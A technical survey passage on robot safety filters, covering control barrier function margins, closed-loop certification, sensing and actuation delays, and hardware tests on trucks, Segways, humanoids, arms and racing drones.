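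Kushwaha and Biron propose a check that an engineer can make before training. It divides the largest change in h that the motors can produce in one step by the margin, and a ratio below 2 is a warning. They tried it on two simulated navigation tasks with a robot that can push forwards and turn:

- When the robot had to circle inside a square, the ratio was 1.38, and no episode was unsafe.
- When it had to run along a corridor, the ratio was 0.91, and 26% of episodes were unsafe under the same learning algorithm. To get away from a wall, the robot must first turn and then push, but the filter looks only one step ahead. With that algorithm, no margin up to eight times the original passed the safety test.

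The check ranked the two tasks correctly, but it also gave a warning for the one that worked.

### Certifying the closed loop

Coverage depends on the policy, and the margin changes where the robot goes, so Kushwaha and Biron test the complete controller instead of the model. They fix a list of margins in advance, from eight times the original down to zero, and start with the largest. A margin passes the test described earlier if at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe. After each pass, they test the next smaller margin on 300 new episodes. They stop at the first failure and keep the last margin that passed.

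They prove that this procedure has at most a 5% chance of selecting a margin with a true rate of unsafe episodes above 5%. It can make that mistake only by passing the first margin on the list that is too risky, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The proof makes no assumption about the model's accuracy.

Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 obtained a certificate. When each of these was run for 200 more episodes, none was unsafe more than 4% of the time. The test also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed after a filter was added. Adding the filter could greatly reduce the return. For policies trained to run with no regard for the speed limit, the average return fell from 7,267 to 543.

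A certificate applies only to one fixed controller, in the environment and from the range of starting states used in the test. Retraining the policy invalidates it. The order in which the margins are tested also matters. On the pole tasks, the largest margin came first and made the constraints impossible to satisfy together, so the first test failed and the smaller margins were never tested. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second list of margins, which raised the overall chance of a wrong certificate to 10%.

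Three hundred episodes is also a small sample. A policy that is unsafe in 3% of episodes meets the 5% target but would pass a given test only about 45% of the time. Certifying a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation, which is feasible in a simulator but slow on a robot.

The test counts only violations of constraints in the filter. The three-dimensional quadrotors passed the test while breaking other limits, such as speed and tilt, in 6.3% of steps on one task and 12.6% on the other. Penalizing violations of all the limits during training reduced both figures to zero and lowered the return by 2% and 4%.

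### Slow updates and unknown delays

Timing errors can make a filter fail even when its model of the robot's motion is correct. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) simulated a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled robot, and required it to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. The controller had only an estimate of the robot's state, from noisy sensors. With an ordinary filter, the robot stayed within the limit at 40 updates per second but crossed it at 20. It also crossed the limit with a delay of 30 ms. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* measured a delay more than four times as long, 127 ms, on a real arm.

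Singletary and colleagues' robust filter enforces the barrier condition for every state the robot might reach before the next update, and allows for error in the estimate. If there is a known delay, it first predicts the state from the commands already sent. This filter kept the Segway within the limit. The paper presents individual runs for these settings, which show that the ordinary filter can fail but not how often.

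Kiss and colleagues simulated a car with a much longer delay of 1.2 seconds. As it approached a slower car, its filter had to keep a safe distance without braking harder than 1.96 m/s². A filter that ignored the delay broke both limits, while one that predicted the state using the correct delay kept both. When the predicting filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car got too close. At the initial closing speed of 6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3.6 m in the 0.6 seconds the filter left out. Adding a robust term to the barrier condition, one that acts mainly near the safety boundary, kept the car safe with the same wrong delay.

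If nobody has measured the delay, the filter can predict further ahead. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) predict the state several steps ahead, assuming the command stays constant, and apply the barrier condition to that prediction. In their first test, a point mass whose commands took effect one step late broke its limits when the filter predicted one step ahead, but stayed within them when the filter predicted three steps ahead.

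The second test was a simulated aircraft with two rotors, which has to tilt before it can move sideways. The filter's model left out the tilting. A lookahead of 40 ms was too short, but 100 ms horizontally and 400 ms vertically worked. The engineer therefore still needs a rough upper limit on the delay when choosing how far to look ahead.

### Where to put the filter

Some robots receive their plans from a remote computer. *Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) compared a filter on the robot with barrier conditions in the remote planner. The filter uses fresh measurements but looks only one step ahead. The planner looks 30 steps ahead but has to predict the current state from old measurements.

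They prove that the remote filter tolerates smaller disturbances, because errors accumulate over the delay. For example, suppose prediction errors neither grow nor shrink from one step to the next, and the barrier condition lets h fall by at most half per step. With a known delay of six steps, the remote filter tolerates at most a tenth of the disturbance that the local one does.

In simulation, a three-joint arm had to reach two points without touching two obstacles. The controllers used a simplified model and had no robust terms. Each row below covers 50 runs, and the clearance is the median over runs of the closest approach to the safety boundary:

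| Delay | Safe runs: local | Remote | Both | Clearance: local | Remote | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms, all known | 98% | 92% | 100% | 0.02 mm | 1.64 mm | 2.07 mm |
| 150 ms, up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.03 mm | 4.88 mm | 4.89 mm |
| 300 ms, all known | 96% | 72% | 100% | 0.02 mm | 1.13 mm | 0.99 mm |
| 300 ms, up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 64% | 100% | 0.02 mm | 3.09 mm | 3.61 mm |

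The remote version usually stayed further from the boundary but crossed it much more often, because its clearance varied more between runs. Typical clearance is therefore a poor guide to safety. The local filter let the arm come within a few hundredths of a millimetre of the boundary and then corrected it abruptly. Its runs scored about 2.7 times worse on the planner's cost measure.

The combination was safe in all 200 runs, although 50 safe runs at one delay setting cannot rule out a violation rate of almost 6%. The safety boundary lay 5 mm outside each obstacle, so a run could count as unsafe without the arm touching anything. This margin may be why a clearance of 0.02 mm was acceptable.

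### Errors nobody injected

A simulation tests only the errors that someone thought to include. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes simulators with wrong parameters from those that lack a mechanism. Varying the mass, friction or delay helps with wrong parameters, but it cannot reveal how a policy responds to a missing mechanism. Many touch sensors, for example, rely on a soft surface deforming, which simulators reproduce only roughly. Feedback then amplifies the error, because each wrong movement takes the robot into states where the simulator may be even less accurate.

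The test set-up may also contain mistakes. When Kushwaha and Biron audited their earlier study, they found that the benchmark had not applied their settings. It had started about a third of the two-dimensional quadrotor episodes, and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones, outside the permitted tilt. One reference path also exceeded the speed limit in 41% of its steps. They withdrew several claims, including a 96.8% reduction in violations measured under these conditions.

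Testing one error at a time also misses combinations of errors. Even in Kushwaha and Biron's mixed test, each episode contained at most one change. A real quadrotor with a heavier load draws more current, which lowers its battery voltage and its maximum thrust. Their simulated quadrotor can produce at most 110% of its normal weight in thrust and needs 105% to carry the extra mass. If its maximum thrust also fell by 5%, only 104.5% would remain, and the quadrotor would sink regardless of its margin.

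## Hardware experiments with safety filters

Several research groups have each tested an ordinary safety filter and a filter with a margin on the same physical machine. In these tests, the commands came from a hand-designed controller or a planner rather than a learned policy.

### A truck whose brakes lag

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a full-size automated truck, without a trailer, that followed another vehicle. Their barrier function is the gap between the vehicles minus a required gap:

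h = D − ρ(v, v_L)

Here D is the actual gap, and ρ depends on the truck's speed v and the lead vehicle's speed v_L. When both drive at 16 m/s (58 km/h), the required gap is 21.5 m. When both stand still, it is 2 m, so the truck can break the constraint slightly without hitting anything. At 16 m/s the truck's cruise controller has a target gap of 25 m, where h is 3.5 m.

In simulation, when the lead vehicle braked hard, the cruise controller alone let the truck get too close, but an ordinary safety filter prevented this. On the road, the truck consistently got too close even with the filter.

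In the filter's model, the truck accelerates and brakes exactly as commanded. The real engine and brakes respond late, and the actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². When Alan and colleagues added the recorded difference to their simulator, the simulated truck failed in the same way, which is good evidence that this difference caused the real failure.

They then added the tunable margin from their earlier theoretical work, in which a smaller ε₀ strengthens the margin everywhere and a larger λ makes it fade faster away from the boundary. For each setting, they calculated the lowest h that the theory permits if the acceleration error never exceeds 4.5 m/s², and then drove the truck three times. The rows below are in order of extra following distance, which is how much further back than 25 m the truck drove before the lead vehicle braked:

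| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum h | Observed minimum h | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.64 m | −1.03 m | 2.22 m |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.59 m | −0.86 m | 3.07 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
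| 3 | 0 | −151.88 m | 2.99 m | 6.19 m |
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |

Five of the nine settings kept h positive. The setting with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 kept h at or above 0.35 m, but it increased the following distance by 4.7 m, or 19%. This setting was guaranteed only to keep h above −4.38 m.

### Why the guarantee did not predict the outcome

The setting with the best guarantee, −3.80 m, had the worst result on the road. A setting with a guarantee of −202.50 m passed.

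The two settings with ε₀ = 0.5 show how this can happen. With both vehicles at 16 m/s and h at 5 m, the extra term requires 0.43 m/s² of additional braking with λ = 0.4 but only 0.26 m/s² with λ = 0.5. At h = 0 both require 3.2 m/s², and λ = 0.5 requires more only when h is negative. The guarantee concerns the lowest h the truck could ever reach, so it depends on how strong the margin is after the truck has broken the constraint, while avoiding a violation depends on how strong the margin is before then.

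Extra following distance predicted the outcome much better. Every setting that added more than 4 m passed, and every setting that added less failed. Before the lead vehicle braked, h was 3.5 m plus the extra distance. The braking then reduced h by 6.7 to 7.8 m in all nine settings, although their margins differed greatly. So in this test the extra term worked much like a back-off, helping mainly by putting the truck further back before the emergency began.

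None of the nine guarantees rules out a collision, because each allows h to fall to −2 m or lower, and h = −2 m at standstill means contact. In the experiments, the vehicles stayed at least 0.7 m apart, because the required gap is never less than 2 m and the worst observed h was −1.27 m.

The guarantees are loose partly because they cover an error of 4.5 m/s² that always acts in the dangerous direction and never ends. At the α = 0.1 per second that Alan and colleagues used, such an error takes tens of seconds to have its full effect, but a truck braking at 5 m/s² from 16 m/s stops in 3.2 seconds.

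The road test also covered only one emergency, from about the same speed each time. To make the runs comparable, Alan and colleagues sent the truck a recording of one braking manoeuvre instead of live data from the vehicle ahead. Three runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. A trailer, a wet road or a lead vehicle that brakes harder could change how much distance the truck needs.

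### Errors in the estimated position

The truck received accurate positions but carried out its commands late. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the opposite case on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. The Segway drove at its top speed of 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from its starting point.

A Segway must lean back to slow down, and it must briefly speed up its wheels to lean back. A barrier function based only on distance would not account for this. The filter therefore simulates a stabilising controller over the next second and accepts only commands that leave this controller able to stop in time.

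Cosner and colleagues compared the camera's position estimates with a motion-capture system and chose 0.4 m as an upper bound on the error. With an ordinary safety filter, the Segway crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds. Its estimated position stayed within the limit, so the robot's own data would have shown a safe run. With the measurement-robust condition and that bound, both the estimated and the true position stayed within the limit.

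This is a demonstration with one trajectory for each filter, and the paper does not measure the loss in performance. The theory implies that the loss is substantial, because covering a position error of 0.4 m requires a margin of at least 0.4 m, a fifth of the permitted distance, even in runs where the camera is accurate. Some constants in the condition came from sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest change found, so a steeper change elsewhere would invalidate the proof.

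A constant bound is also a poor fit for a robot whose position error changes over time. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, drove a tracked robot along a winding path on a raised concrete platform outdoors, with two obstacles in its way. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. Uncertainty in these estimates grows between position fixes, and the estimator calculated a 95% confidence region during the drive.

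They used the barrier condition with two margin terms, γ₁ and γ₂, that Nanayakkara and colleagues had proposed. With both set to zero, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. They also compared three ways of setting the terms, first in simulation with a constant error bound and then on the robot. The times show how long the robot deviated from its reference path:

| Margin | In simulation | On the robot |
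|---|---|---|
| Constant | safe, 30.5 s | safe, 35.8 s |
| Larger near the boundary | safe, 25.3 s | constraint broken, 26.3 s |
| Adapted to the current uncertainty | safe, 26.9 s | safe, 16.6 s |

The margin in the second row depends only on h, like the one on the truck. It did well in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but on the robot it did not grow when the position estimate became less certain.

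The adaptive version in the last row uses the estimator's confidence region. It samples positions within that region and calculates how much the filter's command would differ between them. It then searches a grid of γ₁ and γ₂ values for the pair that minimises the possible violation. This also deals with the theoretical problem that larger terms can make the controller more sensitive to errors in the estimate. The search took about 13 ms of the 20 ms available in each control step.

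The adaptive margin more than halved the deviation time compared with the constant margin. Its safety depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, and even a correct 95% region leaves out the true position 5% of the time. Daş and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each controller.

### Robots that cannot follow the command

Filters often use a much simpler model than the robot's full equations of motion. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) models a Crazyflie drone as a point that accelerates as commanded and treats everything else about its flight as a disturbance.

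Knoedler and colleagues' filter calculates its barrier function while the drone flies. It simulates a fixed backup policy over the next 5 seconds and records the worst constraint violation. The robust version repeats this with 64 randomly sampled disturbances and keeps the worst result. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. Checking only those steps would give a wrong estimate of how the stopping point depends on the drone's speed, so they fit a smooth curve between the steps. The filter ran 100 times per second on a laptop.

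The experiment used six random flight paths, with an obstacle placed where the paths were densest. With α = 5, the drone collided on all six paths with the ordinary filter and on none with the robust one. That is a clear difference for such a small test, though six flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 39%. The robust filter also protects only against the disturbances it samples. The paper does not report the size of the model error, so the result is hard to apply to another drone.

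The ordinary filter also avoided the obstacle when α was small enough, so an engineer can sometimes use a lower α instead of an explicit margin. But Knoedler and colleagues point out that the right value is hard to know in advance. The robust filter was safe at every value they tried, so they could choose α for performance.

The gap between the model and the robot is larger for ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot that steers with three flywheels. The filter in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Compton, Cohen and Ames, 2024) treats ARCHER as a point that immediately takes on any commanded velocity. The real robot can change its velocity only when its foot touches the ground.

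The proof by Molnar and colleagues covers a robot that lags behind its velocity commands, but only if the error vanishes quickly. ARCHER always has some error left. Compton and colleagues prove that a constant margin can cover what remains if it has a known bound, but such a margin would also slow the robot down when it is tracking well. They instead look for the smallest margin that would keep the robot safe from its current state, and train a neural network to predict it:

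1. Simulate many robots with the network's current margins.
2. At each state they visit, find the worst shortfall in the barrier condition over the period that follows.
3. Raise the target margin for that state if there was a shortfall, and lower it if there was room to spare.
4. Retrain the network on the new targets, with a heavier penalty for margins that are too small than for margins that are too large.

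ARCHER is very sensitive to the position of its centre of mass, which is uncertain on the real robot, so the simulations used different positions.

On hardware, ARCHER had to cross an area with several obstacles. It broke the safety constraint several times in one trip with the ordinary filter, but did not break it with the learned margin. The margin rose while the robot was in the air and dropped sharply when the robot landed and could correct its velocity.

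A version that ran the simulations during operation, without a neural network, also kept ARCHER safe. It updated only about 5 times per second, compared with 100 for the network, so it missed the changes within each hop. Compton and colleagues think it stayed safe partly because the barrier condition naturally tolerates some error. The network has no proof of its own, and one successful trip is little evidence of how often it would fail.

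*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* reports that a filter of this layered type enforced several constraints at once on a physical humanoid during walking, teleoperation and balancing on one leg.

### Estimating the error on an industrial arm

Manufacturers often lock a robot's inner controller, which turns motion commands into motor torques. Users can send positions or velocities but can't see or change how the arm follows them. In *Disturbance Compensation for Safe Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems with Closed Architecture*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this situation on a PUMA 500 arm with a poor inner controller. Their safety filter used no information about that controller's structure.

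Zhang and colleagues' filter uses a simple model of the arm that leaves out even gravity. Like Daş and Murray's filter, it corrects for a disturbance that an observer estimates during operation. Their observer estimates the disturbance to the arm's motion itself, while Daş and Murray's estimates only its effect on h. For a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues tuned both observers to give similar results without a margin.

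The gripper had to stay on one side of a virtual wall while it carried payloads of 1, 1.5 and 2 kg. These are the lowest values of h across the payloads:

| Filter | Lowest h |
|---|---|
| No disturbance estimate | 5.9 mm |
| Zhang and colleagues' estimate | −0.366 mm |
| Daş and Murray's estimate | −0.597 mm |
| Zhang and colleagues' estimate, plus an error bound | 26.1 mm |
| Daş and Murray's estimate, plus an error bound | 56.8 mm |

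The filter with no estimate was safe here, but the two more sophisticated filters without an error bound were not. The model error probably happened to push the arm away from the wall. Correcting for it removed that accidental protection and let the gripper move right up to the wall, where a small remaining error took it across.

The ordinary filter failed when the error pushed the gripper the other way, towards the wall. Zhang and colleagues created this error by applying a constant 6 volts to the waist motor, and the gripper crossed the wall. It also crossed a virtual floor because the model left out gravity. With the disturbance estimate added to the filter, the gripper stayed on the safe side in both tests. An ordinary filter can therefore pass a test by luck if the test includes errors in only one direction.

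The paper does not state how many safety runs each result covers. A separate test of tracking accuracy, which had no safety boundary, used five runs per payload.

### Worst-case margins and tuned margins

The arm gives the clearest comparison between a margin based on an error bound and the margin the robot needed. With Zhang and colleagues' observer, moving the wall by 0.4 mm would have prevented the violation in these runs, but the margin from the error bound moved the arm by 26.5 mm, about 70 times as far. With Daş and Murray's observer, 0.6 mm would have been enough, but the margin moved the arm by 57 mm.

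Zhang and colleagues used the fastest change they found between successive disturbance estimates as their bound. Sensor noise makes these differences look larger than the true changes, which probably explains some of the excess. They advise leaving out the bound if the filter is already safe without it and the rate of change is hard to estimate, but an engineer who does this is relying on the tests to show that the filter is safe.

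For the truck at 16 m/s, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² changes dh/dt by 1.58 m/s, so an error of 4.5 m/s² changes it by 7.1 m/s. The simplest robust barrier condition would require the filter to allow for this change in full. With α = 0.1 per second, the filter would then permit steady driving only if 0.1 × h were at least 7.1 m/s. This requires an h of 71 m and a following distance of about 93 m, compared with the 29.7 m that passed the road test.

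Part of this distance is due to the choice of α. With α = 1 per second, the same calculation gives about 29 m, close to the tuned result. But the filter would then brake later and harder, relying on brakes whose slow response caused the original problem.

None of the bounds in these experiments was proved, so larger errors could occur even though engineers call such bounds worst-case. The truck's 4.5 m/s² is the largest error in the recordings plus a small allowance. The Segway's 0.4 m comes from a comparison with motion capture, and the tracked robot's region comes from its own estimator. The errors can also depend on the filter. Alan and colleagues measured the truck's error before they added the margin, and a lagging brake can produce a larger error when a new filter brakes more abruptly.

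A tuned margin avoids extra caution against errors that never occur, but it is specific to the conditions in which it was tuned. The tracked robot's second margin, for example, was safe in simulation but failed once the uncertainty varied. On the truck, a setting that passed and one that failed differed by less than a metre of following distance. An engineer who tuned for the shortest safe distance would end up close to the point of failure, with only three runs to judge which side of it the truck was on.

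The experiments also suggest that a margin reduces performance less if it varies with whatever makes the error grow. ARCHER's margin rose when the robot left the ground, and the tracked robot's rose when its position became less certain. For the truck, a margin that varied with h had a far better guarantee than a constant one, but the two performed almost identically on the road. With the constant margin (ε₀ = 4, λ = 0), the truck followed 4.69 m further back and kept h above 1 m. With the varying margin (ε₀ = 0.8, λ = 0.25), it followed 4.34 m further back and kept h above 0.7 m.

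## Hardware experiments with learned policies

A policy trained in simulation may need more margin than the hand-designed controllers on the truck and the Segway did, because training can favour motions that are safe only in the simulator. As and colleagues found this problem on both robots they tested, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within their safety budget in simulation but exceeded it on the hardware.

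### Charging a policy for disagreement between simulators

A robot can reach unsafe states more often in reality than on average across simulators, even if every simulator is nearly right. As and colleagues give a small example in which a robot chooses between two actions, and the one that earns more reward also leads to an unsafe state more often. Suppose that action leads there with a probability of 55% in every simulator and 60% in reality. If the safety limit allows 55%, training picks that action and the real robot exceeds the limit.

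The paper then proves a bound:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

Here γ is the discount factor, and L is an upper bound on how much the expected future cost changes per unit change in the state. The mismatch is the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation.

Errors in single steps can add up and make the second term large. Suppose γ is 0.99, each predicted position is off by 1 mm, and a 1 mm difference can change the expected future cost by 0.1. The second term is then 99 × 0.1 = 9.9. With a budget of 25, the policy would have to keep its simulated cost below 15.1.

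Nobody can measure the mismatch without running the robot, so SPiDR estimates it from simulation alone. At each training step, it passes the same state and action to several simulators with different parameters, and adds up the variances of their predictions for each component of the next state. Call this sum v. Training then uses the cost

c + λv

where λ is a number that the engineer picks. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same.

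If an arm moves slowly towards the wall, simulators with different motors and payloads predict almost the same motion, and v is small. If it brakes hard at the last moment, their predictions of its speed an instant later differ, which increases the penalty. The penalty works like a back-off that is large in uncertain situations and small elsewhere.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that if a policy's penalised cost is within the budget, its cost on the real robot is too, provided that the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term. Whether the simulators disagree enough to meet this condition depends on two further assumptions, that the real robot behaves much like the average of the simulators and that the simulators always disagree at least a little. If none of the simulators models the battery, they can agree closely and still be wrong.

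The right λ also depends on quantities that are unknown before deployment. The paper's procedure starts with the largest λ in a range where the penalty is about as large as the original cost, then lowers it in tests on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The policies train only in simulation, but choosing λ this way uses hardware data. The first run is safe only if the initial guess for λ is high enough.

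### The race car and the quadruped

The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes had a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and each step in which any joint entered the outer 25% of its range added 1 to the cost. This constraint already included a margin before the mechanical limits. The legs can hit each other before a joint reaches its limit, which can damage the robot or make it fall.

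As and colleagues ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR kept the average cost within the budget on both robots, in simulation and on hardware. Domain randomization alone did so only in simulation. A second learning algorithm gave the same result on the Go1.

The added caution did not noticeably reduce performance. On the car it helped, because the policies trained with domain randomization often overshot the goal and SPiDR's slower policies did not. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost about the same amount of reward when they moved from simulation to hardware.

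However, the budget is an average, so it permits some collisions, and five runs per policy are too few to show how often the car collided.

An ordinary back-off, which lowers the simulated budget, did worse on the car. When As and colleagues lowered the budget to 7.5, and then to zero, the real cost fell but remained too high. At zero, the training algorithm found no policy that satisfied the constraint, so the poor result is partly due to the algorithm. The researchers also argue that a lower budget penalises every state equally, including those the simulators predict well.

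Wider randomization did not prevent violations either. In a simulated version of the car task, the training simulators left out tyre forces that the test simulator included. As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still broke the constraint. SPiDR satisfied it, although its training simulators also lacked tyre forces. This is probably because those simulators disagreed most at high speed, where tyre forces also matter most. Disagreement can therefore serve as a proxy for an unmodelled error, but only if the two are large in the same situations.

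These results also weaken the evidence from hardware demonstrations that relied on domain randomization to handle the sim-to-real gap, such as those of robust safe gradient flow.

### A humanoid with a safety filter

A filter can add a margin after training. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested one on a Unitree H1 humanoid in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They had trained the robot's walking policy to respect limits on joint position and torque and to keep its ankles from colliding. Breaking a limit during training could end the episode early, which discourages violations but does not rule them out.

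The filter chooses joint accelerations that satisfy barrier conditions on joint position, joint speed and the distance between body parts, and that need no more torque than the motors can supply. It also needed a disturbance observer, because the real robot's mass differed from the official model's by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model by adding known masses and checking how well the robot tracked its commands. They used the corrected model for both training and the filter, although it was still imperfect.

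They ran each controller for about a minute and counted violations per second across all joints:

| Limit | Policy alone, simulation | Policy alone, robot | With filter, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 |

The policy broke its torque limits in simulation despite its training, and did so almost three times as often on the robot. The filter reduced total violations by 92%, but 97% of that reduction was in torque violations. Clipping each torque command at its limit would probably have achieved the same reduction.

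The remaining violations were all in joint speed, which the policy had not been trained to limit. The filter made little difference to these. A second version of the filter, which tried to preserve the policy's accelerations instead of its torques, had 1.32 speed violations per second, more than the policy alone. Each controller walked for only a minute, so these differences may be due to chance.

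Muraccioli and colleagues derive the same bound, δ/α, on the excess speed, where δ is the acceleration error that the observer leaves uncorrected. The observer reacts late, especially when a foot hits the ground. In simulation, where its estimates were almost exact, both versions of the filter eliminated all violations.

The counts do not measure how serious the violations were. A joint that exceeds its speed limit by 1% counts the same as one that exceeds it by 50%.

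The two versions also depended on the model to different degrees. On the robot, the torque version changed the policy's torques by 2.6 Nm on average, and the acceleration version by 12.4 Nm. These larger changes should keep the acceleration version closer to the policy's intended accelerations. It was 14% closer in simulation but only 1% closer on the robot, because it calculates those accelerations from the imperfect mass model.

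In simulations by Muraccioli and colleagues, the filter protected a humanoid's joints but did not prevent falls, which can also damage the robot. They ran 200 walks at high commanded speed and stopped each one at the first fall or serious joint-limit violation. Without the filter, every walk ended in a violation, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the torque version, every walk ended in a fall, after a median of 3.1 seconds. When they ignored violations, the unfiltered policy took about as long to fall.

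On uneven simulated ground, the filter sometimes had no solution because its constraints conflicted. It then had to either damp the robot's motion or return to the unfiltered policy with clipped torques. The robot survived for about 10 to 11 seconds with either response, and for about as long without the filter.

### An arm outside its training conditions

Muraccioli and colleagues also ran the filter on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, using a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints. Under normal conditions, the arm moved back and forth between two points 200 mm apart, and the filter did not measurably change its path.

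They then replaced the joint configuration that the policy uses as its reference with the manufacturer's default. The policy drove a joint past its limit, and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With either version of the filter, the joint stayed within its limit.

The arm did better than the humanoid partly because it is bolted down, accepts torque commands directly and has no feet hitting the ground. The arm's test was also easier because it changed the policy's starting conditions without adding a large error to the filter's model. The test shows that a filter can stop a policy that behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't show how much model error the filter tolerates.

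### Learning on the real robot

If the simulator is wrong, a policy can continue training on the real robot, but it has to stay safe while it tries new actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) did this with a KUKA arm that plays air hockey.

Their method rewrites each constraint k(s) ≤ 0 as

k(s) + μ = 0

where μ ≥ 0 is the remaining room. For the gripper and the wall, μ is the distance between them. The states and values of μ that satisfy all of these equations form a surface, the constraint manifold. The policy's output selects a direction along this surface. As μ approaches zero, the directions available to the policy contain less and less motion towards the limit, so that any output is safe if the model is correct. There is no separate filter to correct a command afterwards.

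If model errors change the state by at most ω per second, and k changes by at most J per unit of change in the state, the violation settles at no more than Jω/λ, where λ is now the strength of the correction that pulls the robot back to the surface. Like the similar bound δ/α, this one assumes that the motors can deliver the correction.

Liu and colleagues first tested a modelling error in simulation by giving the method the wrong maximum speed for the arm. When the value was too low, the arm hit the puck more slowly and generally broke fewer constraints. When it was too high, the method asked for speeds that the arm could not reach, and violations became more common. With the correct value, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to tracking error and the low control rate of 50 commands per second.

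On the real arm, 21 constraints limited the joint angles and kept the arm from hitting the table. The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on hardware. After 3,000 more episodes on the real arm, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. In evaluations of 100 episodes each, the largest constraint violation remained "close to zero".

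The constraints held even while the policy was missing at least three quarters of its shots. Most of the simulator's errors involved the fine aim of the strike and the puck's motion on an uneven cushion of air. The constraints don't depend on the puck, but on the arm's geometry and joint angles, which engineers know accurately. A policy can therefore have a large sim-to-real gap in task performance and still need only a small safety margin.

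"Close to zero" also means that some violations may have occurred. An engineer choosing a margin needs to know both how many there were and how large they were, but the air-hockey results include only the size of the largest violation, and the humanoid results include only the number.

### Racing drones and thrust held in reserve

Drone racing tests policies that use all the thrust the motors can deliver. The drone has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible, and the fastest path keeps at least some motors at their limits almost all the time. If a gust or a modelling error pushes the drone off that path, no thrust is left to bring it back.

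The conventional remedy is to plan with less thrust than the drone has. In *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2021), researchers used a drone whose maximum thrust was about 4 times its weight. They computed the fastest lap for several lower limits and flew two of the plans:

| Thrust-to-weight ratio in the plan | Thrust in reserve | Planned lap time | Flown |
|---|---|---|---|
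| 3.6 | 10% | 5.81 s | no |
| 3.3 | 17.5% | 6.10 s | yes |
| 3.15 | 21% | 6.27 s | yes |
| 2.5 | 37.5% | 7.14 s | no |

Raising the reserve from 10% to 17.5% adds 0.29 seconds per lap, or 5%. Both flown plans were faster than the best laps of two professional pilots. Even with this reserve, the drone was typically about 0.7 m from its planned position. The researchers attribute this error to uncorrected latency, a drag model that was inaccurate at high speed, and a flight controller tuned for human pilots.

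### A policy trained for the full thrust range

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two model-based controllers with a learned policy on the same track. One controller followed a precomputed fastest trajectory, which specifies where the drone should be at every moment. The other followed a path but could choose its speed along it. The learned policy was trained in simulators with varied thrust and drag and rewarded for progress towards the centre of the next gate.

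The table gives the share of successful runs and the average lap time:

| Test | Fixed trajectory | Path with free timing | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, varied thrust and drag | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The fixed trajectory was the fastest in the simulator that matched its model, but it was the first to fail elsewhere. On the real drone, it caused a crash immediately after launch. The same approach had worked every time when it kept some thrust in reserve, at 6.12 seconds per lap. The learned policy was about 13% faster than that but failed in 15% of runs. The difference in reliability is uncertain because the slower approach's success rate comes from only four timed laps.

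To find out why the learned policy coped better, Song and colleagues trained two policies without any randomization, one to follow the fixed trajectory and the other to make progress through the gates. In the realistic simulator, the first failed and the second passed every gate. The second flew closer to the centre of the gates, so it had more room for error. It also didn't have to reach each point at a set time, whereas a drone that falls behind a fixed trajectory tries to catch up, which may require thrust it doesn't have.

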